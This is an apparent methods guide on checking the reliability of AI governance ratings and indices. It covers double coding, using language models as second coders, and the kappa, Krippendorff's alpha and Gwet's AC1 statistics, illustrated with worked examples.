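# Reliability checks for AI governance ratings: agreement between coders, correlation with other indices, and sensitivity of rankings

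## How AI governance ratings are made and where they can go wrong

An AI governance rating is a score that an outside group gives a company or country for how it manages artificial intelligence. It might cover whether a company discloses the data behind its models, or whether a country has rules on the use of AI in public services. The group's coders, usually people and sometimes language models, read documents and answer the same questions, called indicators, about every company or country. Each answer is a code, and the written rules for assigning codes form the codebook. A formula turns the codes into a single score, and most groups then publish a ranking. The indicators and the score together make up an index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's 2023 edition influenced the transparency requirements of the European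 Union's AI Act. Because some indices affect policy in this way, it matters whether a second team following the same instructions would produce the same ranking.

The published papers on the AI Pluralism Index leave open how reliable its ratings are. The index rates AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape those systems. Mushkani (2025) states in the abstract of *Measuring What Matters* that the project assesses reliability through agreement between coders, correlation with other indices and sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the ranking after changing the choices behind it. The body of the paper sets out a plan in which two coders score the same sample of items in each release. The team then drops indicators, or whole groups of them, and summarises the effect on the ranking with Kendall's tau, a coefficient that equals 1 when two rankings put every pair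 in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. Under the plan, release notes also give each developer's rank interval, the lowest and highest rank it takes across the alternative calculations.

Mushkani reports scores and coverage (the share of indicators for which the team found evidence), but no agreement coefficient, correlation or tau. Mushkani (2026), the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, repeats the pilot scores and announcements, again without these figures. It refers readers to the earlier paper for details of the validation. In both versions, Mushkani promises reliability statistics in later releases.

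In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the ten other developers that Mushkani lists, nine scored between about 0.14 and 0.17, so third and eleventh place are about 0.03 apart. Without a measure of coding error, readers can't tell whether that gap reflects a real difference between the developers.

### Six indices

Most of the best-known ratings cover companies. Wan and colleagues score 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, giving one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Another group of researchers scored companies by comparing what each had made public with the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety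 Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 of these documents. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% meant that a framework did not mention a criterion and 100% meant that the company had put it into practice in an exemplary way.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gives each of nine companies a grade from A to F in each of six domains, based on evidence organised under 37 indicators. The AI Pluralism Index sorts its indicators into four equally weighted groups and covers public and non-profit developers as well as companies.

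The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries and jurisdictions on 38 indicators. It uses data from other organisations and a survey that researchers in each country fill in.

### From document to rank

Chile ranks 14th in the Global Index on Responsible AI, with 61.91 points out of 100. Part of the evidence for that score is Public Procurement Directive No. 44, which Chile's public purchasing authority issued in December 2023 for agencies that buy AI systems. Public procurement is one of the index's 17 policy indicators.

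Raters first have to find the relevant documents, and they can miss some or include irrelevant ones. Wan and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much relevant material searchers miss. For six companies that supplied no report of their own, team members searched public sources by hand while an AI agent searched the same kinds of source in parallel. The agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators per company, 13 on average. It missed information the team had found on 4 to 16 indicators, 8 on average, and also returned material that only looked relevant. The team's gaps remained even though its members were experts who had spent weeks searching, but not every gap would have changed a code.

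The researcher then codes whether the directive is binding, how wide its scope is, and whether it provides for its own implementation. Adams and colleagues give binding instruments higher values than non-binding ones, but Directive No. 44 is an official directive that has "recommendations" in its title, so two sensible coders could disagree about whether it is binding. Some coding errors are slips and others come from vague rules, but a codebook can also contain a clear rule that gives credit for the wrong thing.

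Normalisation then puts all indicators on a common scale, 0 to 100 in this index. The step looks harmless, but it fixes how much a given difference counts. Mushkani's formula for indicators that are counts, such as the number of languages a product supports, shows the effect:

s(c) = min(1, log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_ref))

Here c is the developer's count and c_ref is the 95th percentile of the counts in that release. If c_ref is 50, a developer with 10 languages scores 0.61, where a straight-line scale would give it 0.20. If other developers add languages and c_ref rises to 100 in the next release, the developer's score falls to 0.52 even though it still has 10 languages. The logarithm keeps one extreme count from dominating, but a different and equally defensible scale would give different scores.

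Adams and colleagues group their indicators into five equally weighted dimensions. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60%, civil society engagement for 10% and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%. These percentages also imply a weight for each indicator, which nobody has stated. Procurement is one of three policy indicators in its dimension, so it makes up 0.60 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 4%, of a country's score before any penalty. Access to redress is one of four policy indicators in its dimension and makes up 3%. Cybersecurity is one of five background indicators in its dimension and makes up 1.2% (own calculations from the published structure). Procurement counts a third more than redress because its group has fewer indicators, though there may be a case for weighting it more heavily. The experts of the Future of Life Institute weigh the evidence at their own discretion,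 and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how they weighted the evidence.

Combining scores into a single rating also involves choices. An average lets a country make up for a poor result in one area with a good one elsewhere. Adams and colleagues average the five dimension scores, then multiply the result by a penalty if they find credible evidence that the government has used AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democratic governance. The multiplier is 0.96 for one documented category of such systems and falls to its minimum of 0.90 for four or more. Chile's dimension scores average 64.49, which the 0.96 multiplier reduces to the published 61.91. Without the penalty, and with every other country's score unchanged, Chile would rank 11th instead of 14th (own calculation). Adams and colleagues warn that such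 evidence may be easier to find in open countries than in those with little independent oversight.

Finally, ranking hides the size of the gaps between scores. Greece is 0.45 points ahead of Chile, and Bulgaria is 0.30 points behind it. If Chile's normalised procurement indicator fell by ten points and nothing else changed, Chile would lose 0.38 points and drop below Bulgaria (own calculation). Adams and colleagues code frameworks on at least seven variables, so a different judgement about whether Directive No. 44 is binding might be enough to cause this. Further down, the six countries from Pakistan in 51st place to Ghana in 56th are within half a point of one another.

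### Reliable but wrong

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a rating would give the same result, and validity is the extent to which the rating measures what its makers claim it measures. Suppose a codebook awards a point for protecting whistleblowers to any company that has published a whistleblowing policy. Ten coders could all find a company's policy on its website and award the point, yet all be wrong because the company also enforces a contract that forbids criticism, and the policy makes staff who speak up no safer. In a similar case in the latest AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute calls Meta's scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy reasonable, but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

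*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which contains a codebook for grading AI safety papers, rightly treats agreement in a small pilot as "evidence of scorability", meaning that coders can apply the rules, and not as a mature validation of the instrument. Under the codebook, whoever settles a disagreement should prefer the lower score unless the paper contains explicit evidence for the higher one. Mushkani has a similar rule for conflicting public claims. When coders follow such a rule from the start, it probably increases agreement, because two unsure coders will choose the same code. It also lowers the score in every doubtful case, and agreement figures don't show by how much.

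### What each check can find

The three checks that Mushkani announces are the standard ones, and they look at different parts of the process.

| Where the error enters | Agreement between coders | Comparison with other indices | Recomputing the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders miss evidence | Only if they search separately | Sometimes | No, though it can put limits on the effect |
| Coders read a rule differently | Yes | Rarely | No |
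| The rule credits the wrong thing | No | Sometimes | No |
| The result depends on scale, weights or formula | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Small gaps in score become differences in rank | Partly, by showing how noisy the codes are | No | Yes |

Agreement between coders who work from the same evidence doesn't show whether that evidence is complete. Wan and colleagues had two people independently code each item from the same file, and they agreed on 89.4% of the codes. The team then sent its initial scores to the companies, whose replies clarified, corrected or updated the disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators per company. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points out of 100, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points to finish at 66. Part of the average increase reflects information that companies newly disclosed, not errors in the initial scores, but it shows that scores can later change substantially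 even when coders agree closely.

Comparison with a second index can expose a mistake that a whole team shares, provided the second index's makers gathered their own evidence and asked a similar question. The result is often hard to interpret, because a low correlation may mean that one of the indices is faulty or that they measure different things, while a high one may only mean that both teams relied on the same company documents. It helps to state in advance what correlation would count as a failure. Mushkani expects the transparency scores to correlate with outside measures of transparency "without complete overlap", a standard that almost any positive correlation short of 1 would meet. The comparison would also have little data, since only six of the twelve developers in the pilot also appear in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

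Recomputing the ranking with other weights and formulas takes the least work of the three checks because it requires no further reading of documents. It shows which positions depend on a choice that the makers could reasonably have made differently, but not which choice is right. It also normally leaves the codes unchanged. If the researcher in Chile had never found Directive No. 44, every alternative ranking would have had the same omission, and Chile's position might have looked stable.

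## Setting up double coding with people or language models

In double coding, two coders independently score the same items. An item is one indicator for one company or country. The team compares the two sets of codes to measure agreement, then settles the differences to produce final scores. If the coders discuss their codes before saving them, the team can no longer measure how much they originally disagreed.

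### Rules that evidence can settle

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were too vague to score as written. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that keep the original wording. For one indicator, coders had to judge whether a company takes steps to protect children, but the wording doesn't specify which steps are enough. Wang and colleagues worked out more specific criteria as disagreements came up during scoring.

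A yes-or-no code gives coders only one boundary to disagree about, but it scores a company that barely qualifies the same as one that does far more. Stelling and colleagues instead use seven levels from 0% to 100%, with a checklist for each criterion. They acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) combines the two approaches in an audit of what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing, which includes consent, pay and emissions. For each document and topic, the coder answers five yes-or-no questions, from whether the document mentions the topic to whether it gives something others can verify, such as a figure or a link. The score is the number of yeses before the first no. When two coders give different scores, the team can see which question they disagreed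 on, so this is probably the best design for indicators that need more than two levels.

The rules should also state which sources count. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) codes how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat AI risks. If the only evidence was a single trade press report, coders had to enter "silent", meaning that the product neither clearly covers the risk nor excludes it. They counted a risk as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. Leung and colleagues chose this marketing rule because others can repeat it, but they acknowledge that it measures claimed coverage, which may differ from what a contract would pay.

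Some cases will remain doubtful under any rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates cases of AI governance on four levels and gives the indicators for each level, a worked example and notes on the borderline ratings, so a second analyst can trace a disagreement to a particular judgement.

A codebook must also specify whether "no" and "unknown" are separate codes. In the scores of Wang and colleagues, a 0 can mean that a company's documents were inadequate or that the search found no documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. Its annotators write "None" for confirmed absence, "None found" when they found no public information, "Not applicable" when the question doesn't fit the product, and "UNSURE" when information might exist somewhere. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 fields.

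If coders give a 0 both when a policy is inadequate and when they can't find one, two coders can agree on a 0 even though only one of them found the policy. Separate codes show that difference, but they also give coders more ways to disagree, so the agreement rate usually falls. It's better to record the two cases separately and calculate agreement twice, once with the codes apart and once with them merged, because splitting a merged code later means going back to the evidence.

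### Practice items and a frozen codebook

Coders need practice before their codes are used. In *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), a project that turns policy documents into rules a computer can check, annotators first complete 30 practice items. Before the main work starts, the team edits the instructions wherever agreement is low.

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, studied how language models respond to users who insist, beg or flatter. Parikh gave two student coders the codebook, a one-page sheet and about 45 minutes on a worked example. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, gave their coders more training. Three coders, who labelled teachers' messages to an AI system, did three rounds of practice, discussed their results and wrote down decisions on borderline cases.

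More training normally raises agreement, but coders who often discuss cases with each other can develop shared habits that aren't written in the codebook. A second team with only the published rules would then get different results. The first team can guard against this by adding every settled case to the codebook and by including at least one coder who took no part in the discussions.

The agreement figure should exclude items that coders used for practice. Parikh built the codebook from 40 transcripts and measured agreement on 50 others. An index of 13 companies can't spare any for practice, but its coders can practise on unrated companies or on documents from an earlier year.

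A pilot with people is necessary to find out which indicators will cause trouble, because language models may not predict this reliably. Parikh had three models rank 17 codes by how consistently two readers would apply them. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the agreement that human coders reached, which, with 17 codes, is compatible with no relationship.

The team should freeze the codebook after the pilot. If a rule changes halfway through, the original coders can recode the earlier items, but they have usually discussed those items by then, so their new codes are no longer independent. New coders can recode the items instead. Otherwise, the team should report agreement under the old rule and say that the rule later changed.

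### Coding everything twice, or a sample

Wan and colleagues double-coded all 1,300 items in their index. This doubles the coding work, but it catches slips in every company's score and allows coder agreement to be compared between companies. If a team instead double-codes 25 of the 100 indicators for each company and finds 89% agreement for one of them, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way (own calculation, assuming a random sample), which is too wide to show whether coders found that company harder to score than another. For an index of a dozen companies, coding everything twice is usually worth the extra work.

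With more items, it makes more sense to double-code only a sample. The Global Index on Responsible AI has 17 policy indicators for 135 countries, or 2,295 items, and a second coder would have to read each country's documents in the original language. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, a second coder checked 75 of 300 items, chosen to include all 20 universities and all 15 test cases.

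A simple random sample can contain very few of the rare codes, which are often the hard ones. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers about coercive control of women, sampled 542 answers by system and language and oversampled the rare categories. Xu and colleagues sampled 230 of their items by document type and score, and made sure every topic appeared.

When a sample contains a larger share of hard items than the index does, the team has to correct the agreement rate. Suppose an index has 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, and coders double-code 50 of each. They agree on 96% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones. The plain average is 83%, but weighting each group by its share of the index gives 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70, or 93.4%. Xu and colleagues make this correction by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

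The choice of sample can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a model and a human coder each classified parliamentary speeches by whether they were about AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.947 on the main set of 538 speeches and 0.679 on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, which a different human coder classified. Both results are useful, but only the first indicates how well coders agree on typical speeches. Researchers who report agreement for an index should therefore explain how they chose the items.

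### Keeping the coders apart

The two coders shouldn't see each other's codes, notes or confidence ratings until both have finished. In *Same violence, different answer*, the coders also didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. A company's name is harder to hide because it appears throughout the company's documents, but a team worried that reputation will influence the codes can remove the name from extracted quotations.

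Staufer and colleagues assigned each annotator a category of questions instead of a set of products. This keeps the treatment of each question consistent across products and lets experts in law or security stay within their field. In double coding, however, the same two people may code a category for every product, and a habit they share won't show up as disagreement. Rotating the pairs within each category reduces this risk.

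The coders can either search for evidence separately or work from a shared file. Both Wan and colleagues and Leung and colleagues used a shared file. With this method, any disagreement comes from how the coders read the evidence and the rules, so the team knows what to fix. Separate searches take more work, but they test the whole process that another team would have to repeat.

The choice of documents in the file can change both scores and rankings. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they used only model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. When they added the documents that the cards refer to, the average rose to 2.82, and IBM's Granite models moved from sixth to first among ten model families.

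A workable compromise is for coders to use a shared file for most items and search separately for a sample. For the sample, each coder searches and codes alone, then receives the other's documents, but not the other's codes, and codes the items again. If agreement rises sharply in the second round, the coders disagreed mainly because they had found different documents, but if it hardly changes, the coding rules probably need revising.

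### Saving the codes and settling differences

In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored vendors from 1 to 10. The team didn't keep the individual scores, so it couldn't calculate agreement between the raters, and it lists this as "a required improvement".

A team needs to record one row for each coder and item, with the code, a supporting quotation, and the versions of the document and codebook. It should lock these rows before anyone compares them. Final scores belong in a separate column so that they never overwrite the originals.

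Settling differences between coders is called adjudication. The simplest way is for the two coders to discuss each difference. This quickly corrects careless mistakes, but the more senior or more stubborn coder may get their way in doubtful cases. A third person can decide instead, as a senior reviewer does in *Executable Governance for AI*.

*PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, used a staged procedure to resolve disagreements between two experts, whose ratings differed by at least two points on 7 of 30 scenarios. Each expert first reread the scenario alone, knowing the other's score, and then the two met with a moderator. If they still couldn't agree, the team dropped the scenario. An index can't drop an indicator for just one company, but it can retire the indicator for all companies if coders keep disagreeing on it.

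The coders can also follow written rules for resolving disagreements. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, has six. Such rules limit the adjudicator's discretion and let outsiders repeat the decisions, but a rule that favours the more conservative code, as in the insurance study, biases the results. Whichever method a team chooses, it should record whether each disagreement came from a slip, missing evidence, an unclear rule or a real difference of judgement, because these need different remedies.

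Parikh's study shows why agreement has to be measured before any of this. Three people each labelled how the models behaved in the same 50 transcripts. Their agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. Parikh, one of the three, then reviewed all three sets of labels, accepting 113 additional labels and rejecting 73. Alpha rose to 0.79.

According to Parikh, the second figure largely measures how consistently one person ruled. It is also partly circular, because at least three of the study's six model coders had already proposed 112 of the 113 labels that Parikh accepted. The revision may still have improved the labels. Parikh revised one set before the second human coder started, and on two frequently changed codes, that set's agreement with the second coder rose from kappas of 0.33 and 0.26 to 0.83 and 0.80. Even so, 0.46 is still the best estimate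 of how well three people agree when they work alone.

### Why reviewing scores is different

SaferAI used a different process to rate frontier safety frameworks. One researcher scored the three dimensions on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. No two people scored the same item independently, so nobody can calculate an agreement statistic.

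The review is still useful because someone who looks at all 12 companies together can notice when two similar passages received different scores, which coders who take one company at a time might miss. SaferAI also publishes its quotations and reasoning for every score, so readers can challenge individual decisions.

A reviewer mostly checks whether an existing score is defensible. Someone who would have given a framework 50% may well accept a colleague's 25%, especially if the colleague has argued for it well. A low correction rate therefore doesn't imply that independent coders would agree. In the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed every field, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350, or 2.7%. Independent coders in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disagreed on 10.6% of items. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly, but the 2.7% figure doesn't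 mean that independent coders would agree on 97.3% of fields.

SaferAI could measure agreement between coders without redoing its existing ratings. If a new coder scored 13 of the 65 criteria for each company, without seeing the published scores or reasoning, that would give 156 pairs of independent scores, covering a fifth of all the ratings.

### A language model as the second coder

A language model can code thousands of items, so it might replace the second human coder. To judge whether it can, a team needs two people and the model to code the same sample. With only one person, the team can't tell whether disagreements arise because the model codes poorly or because the task is hard.

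In Xu and colleagues' study, two doctoral students independently coded 80 of the items without seeing the answers from the model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The students gave the same score on 79% of items, while the model matched a student on 69%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.87 between the students and 0.80 between the model and a student.

Xu and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the model and the students, but they tested only 80 items. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa runs from 0.19 lower for the model to 0.02 higher. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is as reliable as a second student. Xu and colleagues also point out that the students and the model used the same questions, so the test can't show whether the questions are good.

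Other studies give mixed results. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a model classified 88 software engineering papers. Liu and colleagues compared three people with five models on 72 codes. They measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that both coders gave a message divided by the number that at least one gave.

| Task | Measure | Between people | Between model and people |
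|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: disclosure, scored 0 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*: research problem, 22 categories | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*: attitude to AI in the research, 3 categories | Kappa | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues: teachers' messages, 72 codes | Jaccard similarity | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The models in the last row did badly by the usual standard. Liu and colleagues then asked an education expert to compare pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a clear preference, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

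Results varied widely around the average, both between models and between codes. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37.3%. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to apply a code for English language skills, yet in disputed cases the expert endorsed it 30% of the time when a person had applied it and 61% when a model had. For a code about teaching material adapted to different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human applications and 27% of the models'. These percentages often rest on fewer than 20 cases, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. Still, the study shows that low agreement with people is not enough reason to reject a model, and a team with a large codebook may need to make that decision separately for each indicator.

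Before relying on a model, a team should check how often it uses each label. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model serving as one of two annotators used only three of five labels in 50 judgements. After a person replaced the model, kappa rose slightly on the five-label scale, from 0.42 to 0.45, but fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on a simpler yes-or-no version. The yes-or-no results alone would have made the model seem the better choice.

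Running the same model twice doesn't provide a second coder. When Xu and colleagues repeated their 230 test items, every answer they received matched the original. This shows that the model's answers are stable, but a model that consistently misapplies a rule will also give matching answers.

A language model used as a coder may be made by one of the companies in the index. In *Same question, different history* (2026), no model codes its own answers, partly because models tend to prefer their own writing. Xu and colleagues used a Google model to assess documents that included Google's, and their human check contained only six items from the relevant model cards, too few to detect favouritism. Parikh used coders from three vendors and recalculated the results leaving out each vendor's coders in turn. The differences between vendors remained. A company index can do the same and report whether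 any company's score changes.

How people use the model's codes also matters. Staufer and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check their annotations, but the prompt included the existing annotation, so this was another review rather than an independent coding. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, the researcher coded with help from an AI agent, while the second coder used no AI and couldn't see the first codes. That design suits a small team because it compares the codes a person and an AI produced together with those of a person working alone.

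In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), two researchers validate the records flagged as low-confidence. This saves work but can miss mistakes in high-confidence records. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus's agreement with people rose steadily from 17% to 83% as its reported confidence increased, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was nearly uninformative between 0.5 and 0.9. A team that relies on confidence should also check a random sample of the high-confidence codes.

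### Errors that coders share

Suppose two coders each get 90% of yes-or-no items right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items, and about 1% of the agreed codes are wrong. If half of each coder's errors are on items the other also gets wrong, agreement rises to 90% although neither coder is more accurate, and nearly 6% of the agreed codes are wrong (own calculation).

Two language models are a poor substitute for a model and a person as coders, because models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one large collection of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, so choosing a second model from another company guards against favouritism more than against shared mistakes.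 In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52.

Disagreement between models can still help find hard items. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models judged answers to riddles, and where they disagreed, people also disagreed 27% of the time, about eight times as often as where the models agreed. But the two models shared around two-thirds of their errors, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct rating. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of model coders debate their differences and found higher accuracy where the debates were intense and stayed unresolved, which is a reason for some suspicion when models reach a quick consensus.

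People and models can share errors too, and a comparison with human codes won't reveal them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that a model that repeats people's mistakes will agree with them. The evidence file can cause such errors. In the study by Xu and colleagues, StarCoder2-15B received full marks for disclosing emissions because its card refers to a paper with emissions figures. Those figures are for two smaller models, and the paper says the estimate for the 15B version will come later. A person reading the paper in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

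The most direct test is to audit codes on which everyone agreed. The team draws a random sample and gives the original documents to someone who hasn't seen the codes. If the auditor finds no errors in 60 agreed items, the true error rate is probably below 5% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). *Same violence, different answer* carried out an audit after its coders reached agreement and revised four codes. Most indices check only disagreements, so they would miss errors in the codes on which everyone agreed.

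A team can also plant items with known answers. In *Executable Governance for AI*, 5% of the items assigned to annotators are hidden checks that the team settled earlier, which show whether standards drift. To detect errors that coders share, the planted items should include traps, such as a safety policy that covers a different product or a report that promises a figure without giving it. The answers should come from someone who checked the original documents, since an answer the same coders once agreed on may contain the error the test is meant to find.

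The blind comparison by Liu and colleagues is better suited to questions of judgement, where no answer is certain. For a governance index, a lawyer or auditor could compare two codes and their supporting quotations without knowing which came from a person. Liu and colleagues used only one expert, and a second would help show whether the preferences are reliable. They also included pairs from two human coders, which showed how the expert chose when no model was involved.

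## Choosing and calculating an agreement statistic

After double coding, a team needs a figure for how well its coders agreed. Several statistics are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same codes. Suppose two coders answer 100 yes-or-no items, made up of 10 indicators for each of 10 companies, and few answers are yes (invented figures):

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
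|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the number of matching codes divided by the number of items:

agreement rate = (2 + 92) / 100 = 0.94

The agreement rate is easy to understand, but it partly reflects chance. If two coders each said yes to a random 5% of items without reading the documents, they would still agree on 90.5% of the items (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement also depends on the number of possible codes. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that coders who choose at random between two equally likely codes agree half the time, but with three codes only a third of the time. An agreement rate of 80% is therefore more impressive on a seven-level scale than on a yes-or-no question.

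### Three corrections for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that coders reached beyond chance with the most they could have reached:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the agreement rate. Pe is the rate expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding the results. Here Pe is the 0.905 above, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Kappa is 0 when agreement equals the chance rate and negative when it is lower.

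Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and yes-or-no codes, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_yes × n_no)

Here n is the total number of codes from both coders, d is the number of items they disagree on, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of yes and no codes. The table contains 200 codes, 10 yes and 190 no, and the coders disagree on 6 items. Alpha is therefore 1 − 199 × 6 / (10 × 190), which is also 0.37.

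Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a statistic called AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no codes, with p as the average share of yes:

Pe = 2 × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.05, Pe is only 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93. With q possible codes, Pe is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the codes, divided by q − 1.

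Kappa is 0.37 and AC1 is 0.93 only because they estimate chance agreement differently, at 90.5% for kappa and 9.5% for AC1. If the coders had disagreed on the same six items but had both said yes to 47 items and no to 47, chance agreement would be 50% under either formula, and kappa, alpha and AC1 would all be 0.88.

### Which figure to trust when yes is rare

This problem comes up often because any index with demanding indicators will have some that hardly any company meets. Gwet illustrates it with two raters who decide whether 125 people have a trait. The raters agree on 94.4% of people, but kappa is only −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94 (own calculations from the published table). Gwet regards a result near zero as plainly wrong for raters who agree so often.

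Gwet argues that coders can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. Kappa's formula treats every code as a possible guess, whereas AC1 is meant to estimate how often coders guessed. If guesses fall evenly on yes and no, frequent guessing would push the share of yes towards half, so a share of 5% suggests that the coders rarely guessed. In the invented table, AC1's formula puts the share of items with a guess at 4 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 19%, and assumes that coders agree by chance on half of those.

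Gwet tested this in a simulation in which 95% of people had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, depending on the sample size, and AC1 was less than 1% below it.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values because they take reliability to mean being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, coders can agree on nearly everything without doing so. They show that when one answer is rare, kappa is close to the share of one coder's rare codes that the other coder also gave. In the invented table, coder B also gave a yes in two of the five cases where coder A did, a share of 0.40, which is close to the kappa of 0.37. The same reasoning supports a low kappa in Gwet's own example, where one rater found two people without the trait and the other found five, but they never picked the same person.

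The result of the simulation depends on how Gwet's raters guess. They toss a fair coin when unsure and are always right otherwise. Coders who must enter the lower score when in doubt behave differently, and a low share of yes could mean they were often in doubt. The coders who never opened the documents would have a kappa of 0 on average but an AC1 of about 0.90 (own calculation), so a high AC1 alone doesn't show that coders can recognise a yes.

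Kappa is weak here because it depends on very few items. If one coder changed a single no to match the other's yes, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52, while AC1 would rise only from 0.93 to 0.94. Gwet's variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about −0.03 to 0.77 (own calculations). The invented data contain too few yeses to show whether the coders can identify them.

If both coders enter "no" for every company, kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero, while AC1 equals 1. *ragR* (2026), which presents software for testing AI systems that answer from documents, reports kappa and AC1 together partly for this reason. But "undefined" describes the result better than a perfect score does, because an indicator that no company meets gives no evidence of how the coders would rate a company that did meet it.

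For a governance index, alpha or kappa should be the main figure, because the rare yeses often distinguish one company from another. The team can also report AC1 if it publishes the four counts in the table. Readers can use the counts to calculate whichever statistic they prefer, and can see that each coder agreed with 2 of the other's 5 yeses and 92 of the other's 95 noes. If there are too few yeses to judge agreement on them, the team can double-code more items where a yes is likely.

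The team should choose its main statistic before it sees the codes, because a team that chose afterwards could nearly always find a statistic that passed. *PrivDev* (2026), a study that maps the types of data software handles to a standard vocabulary, sets a pass mark for reliability and applies it to the agreement rate, AC1 and AC2 (a weighted form of AC1), but not to alpha. That choice is defensible when it's made in advance.

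### Codes with an order

Kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a scale of "none", "partial" and "full", it treats "none" against "full" as no worse than "partial" against "full". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by giving partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average observed disagreement weight, and De is the average expected by chance, given how often each coder used each level. Linear weights are proportional to the distance between two levels, and quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that distance. With quadratic weights, a gap of two levels therefore counts four times as much as a gap of one.

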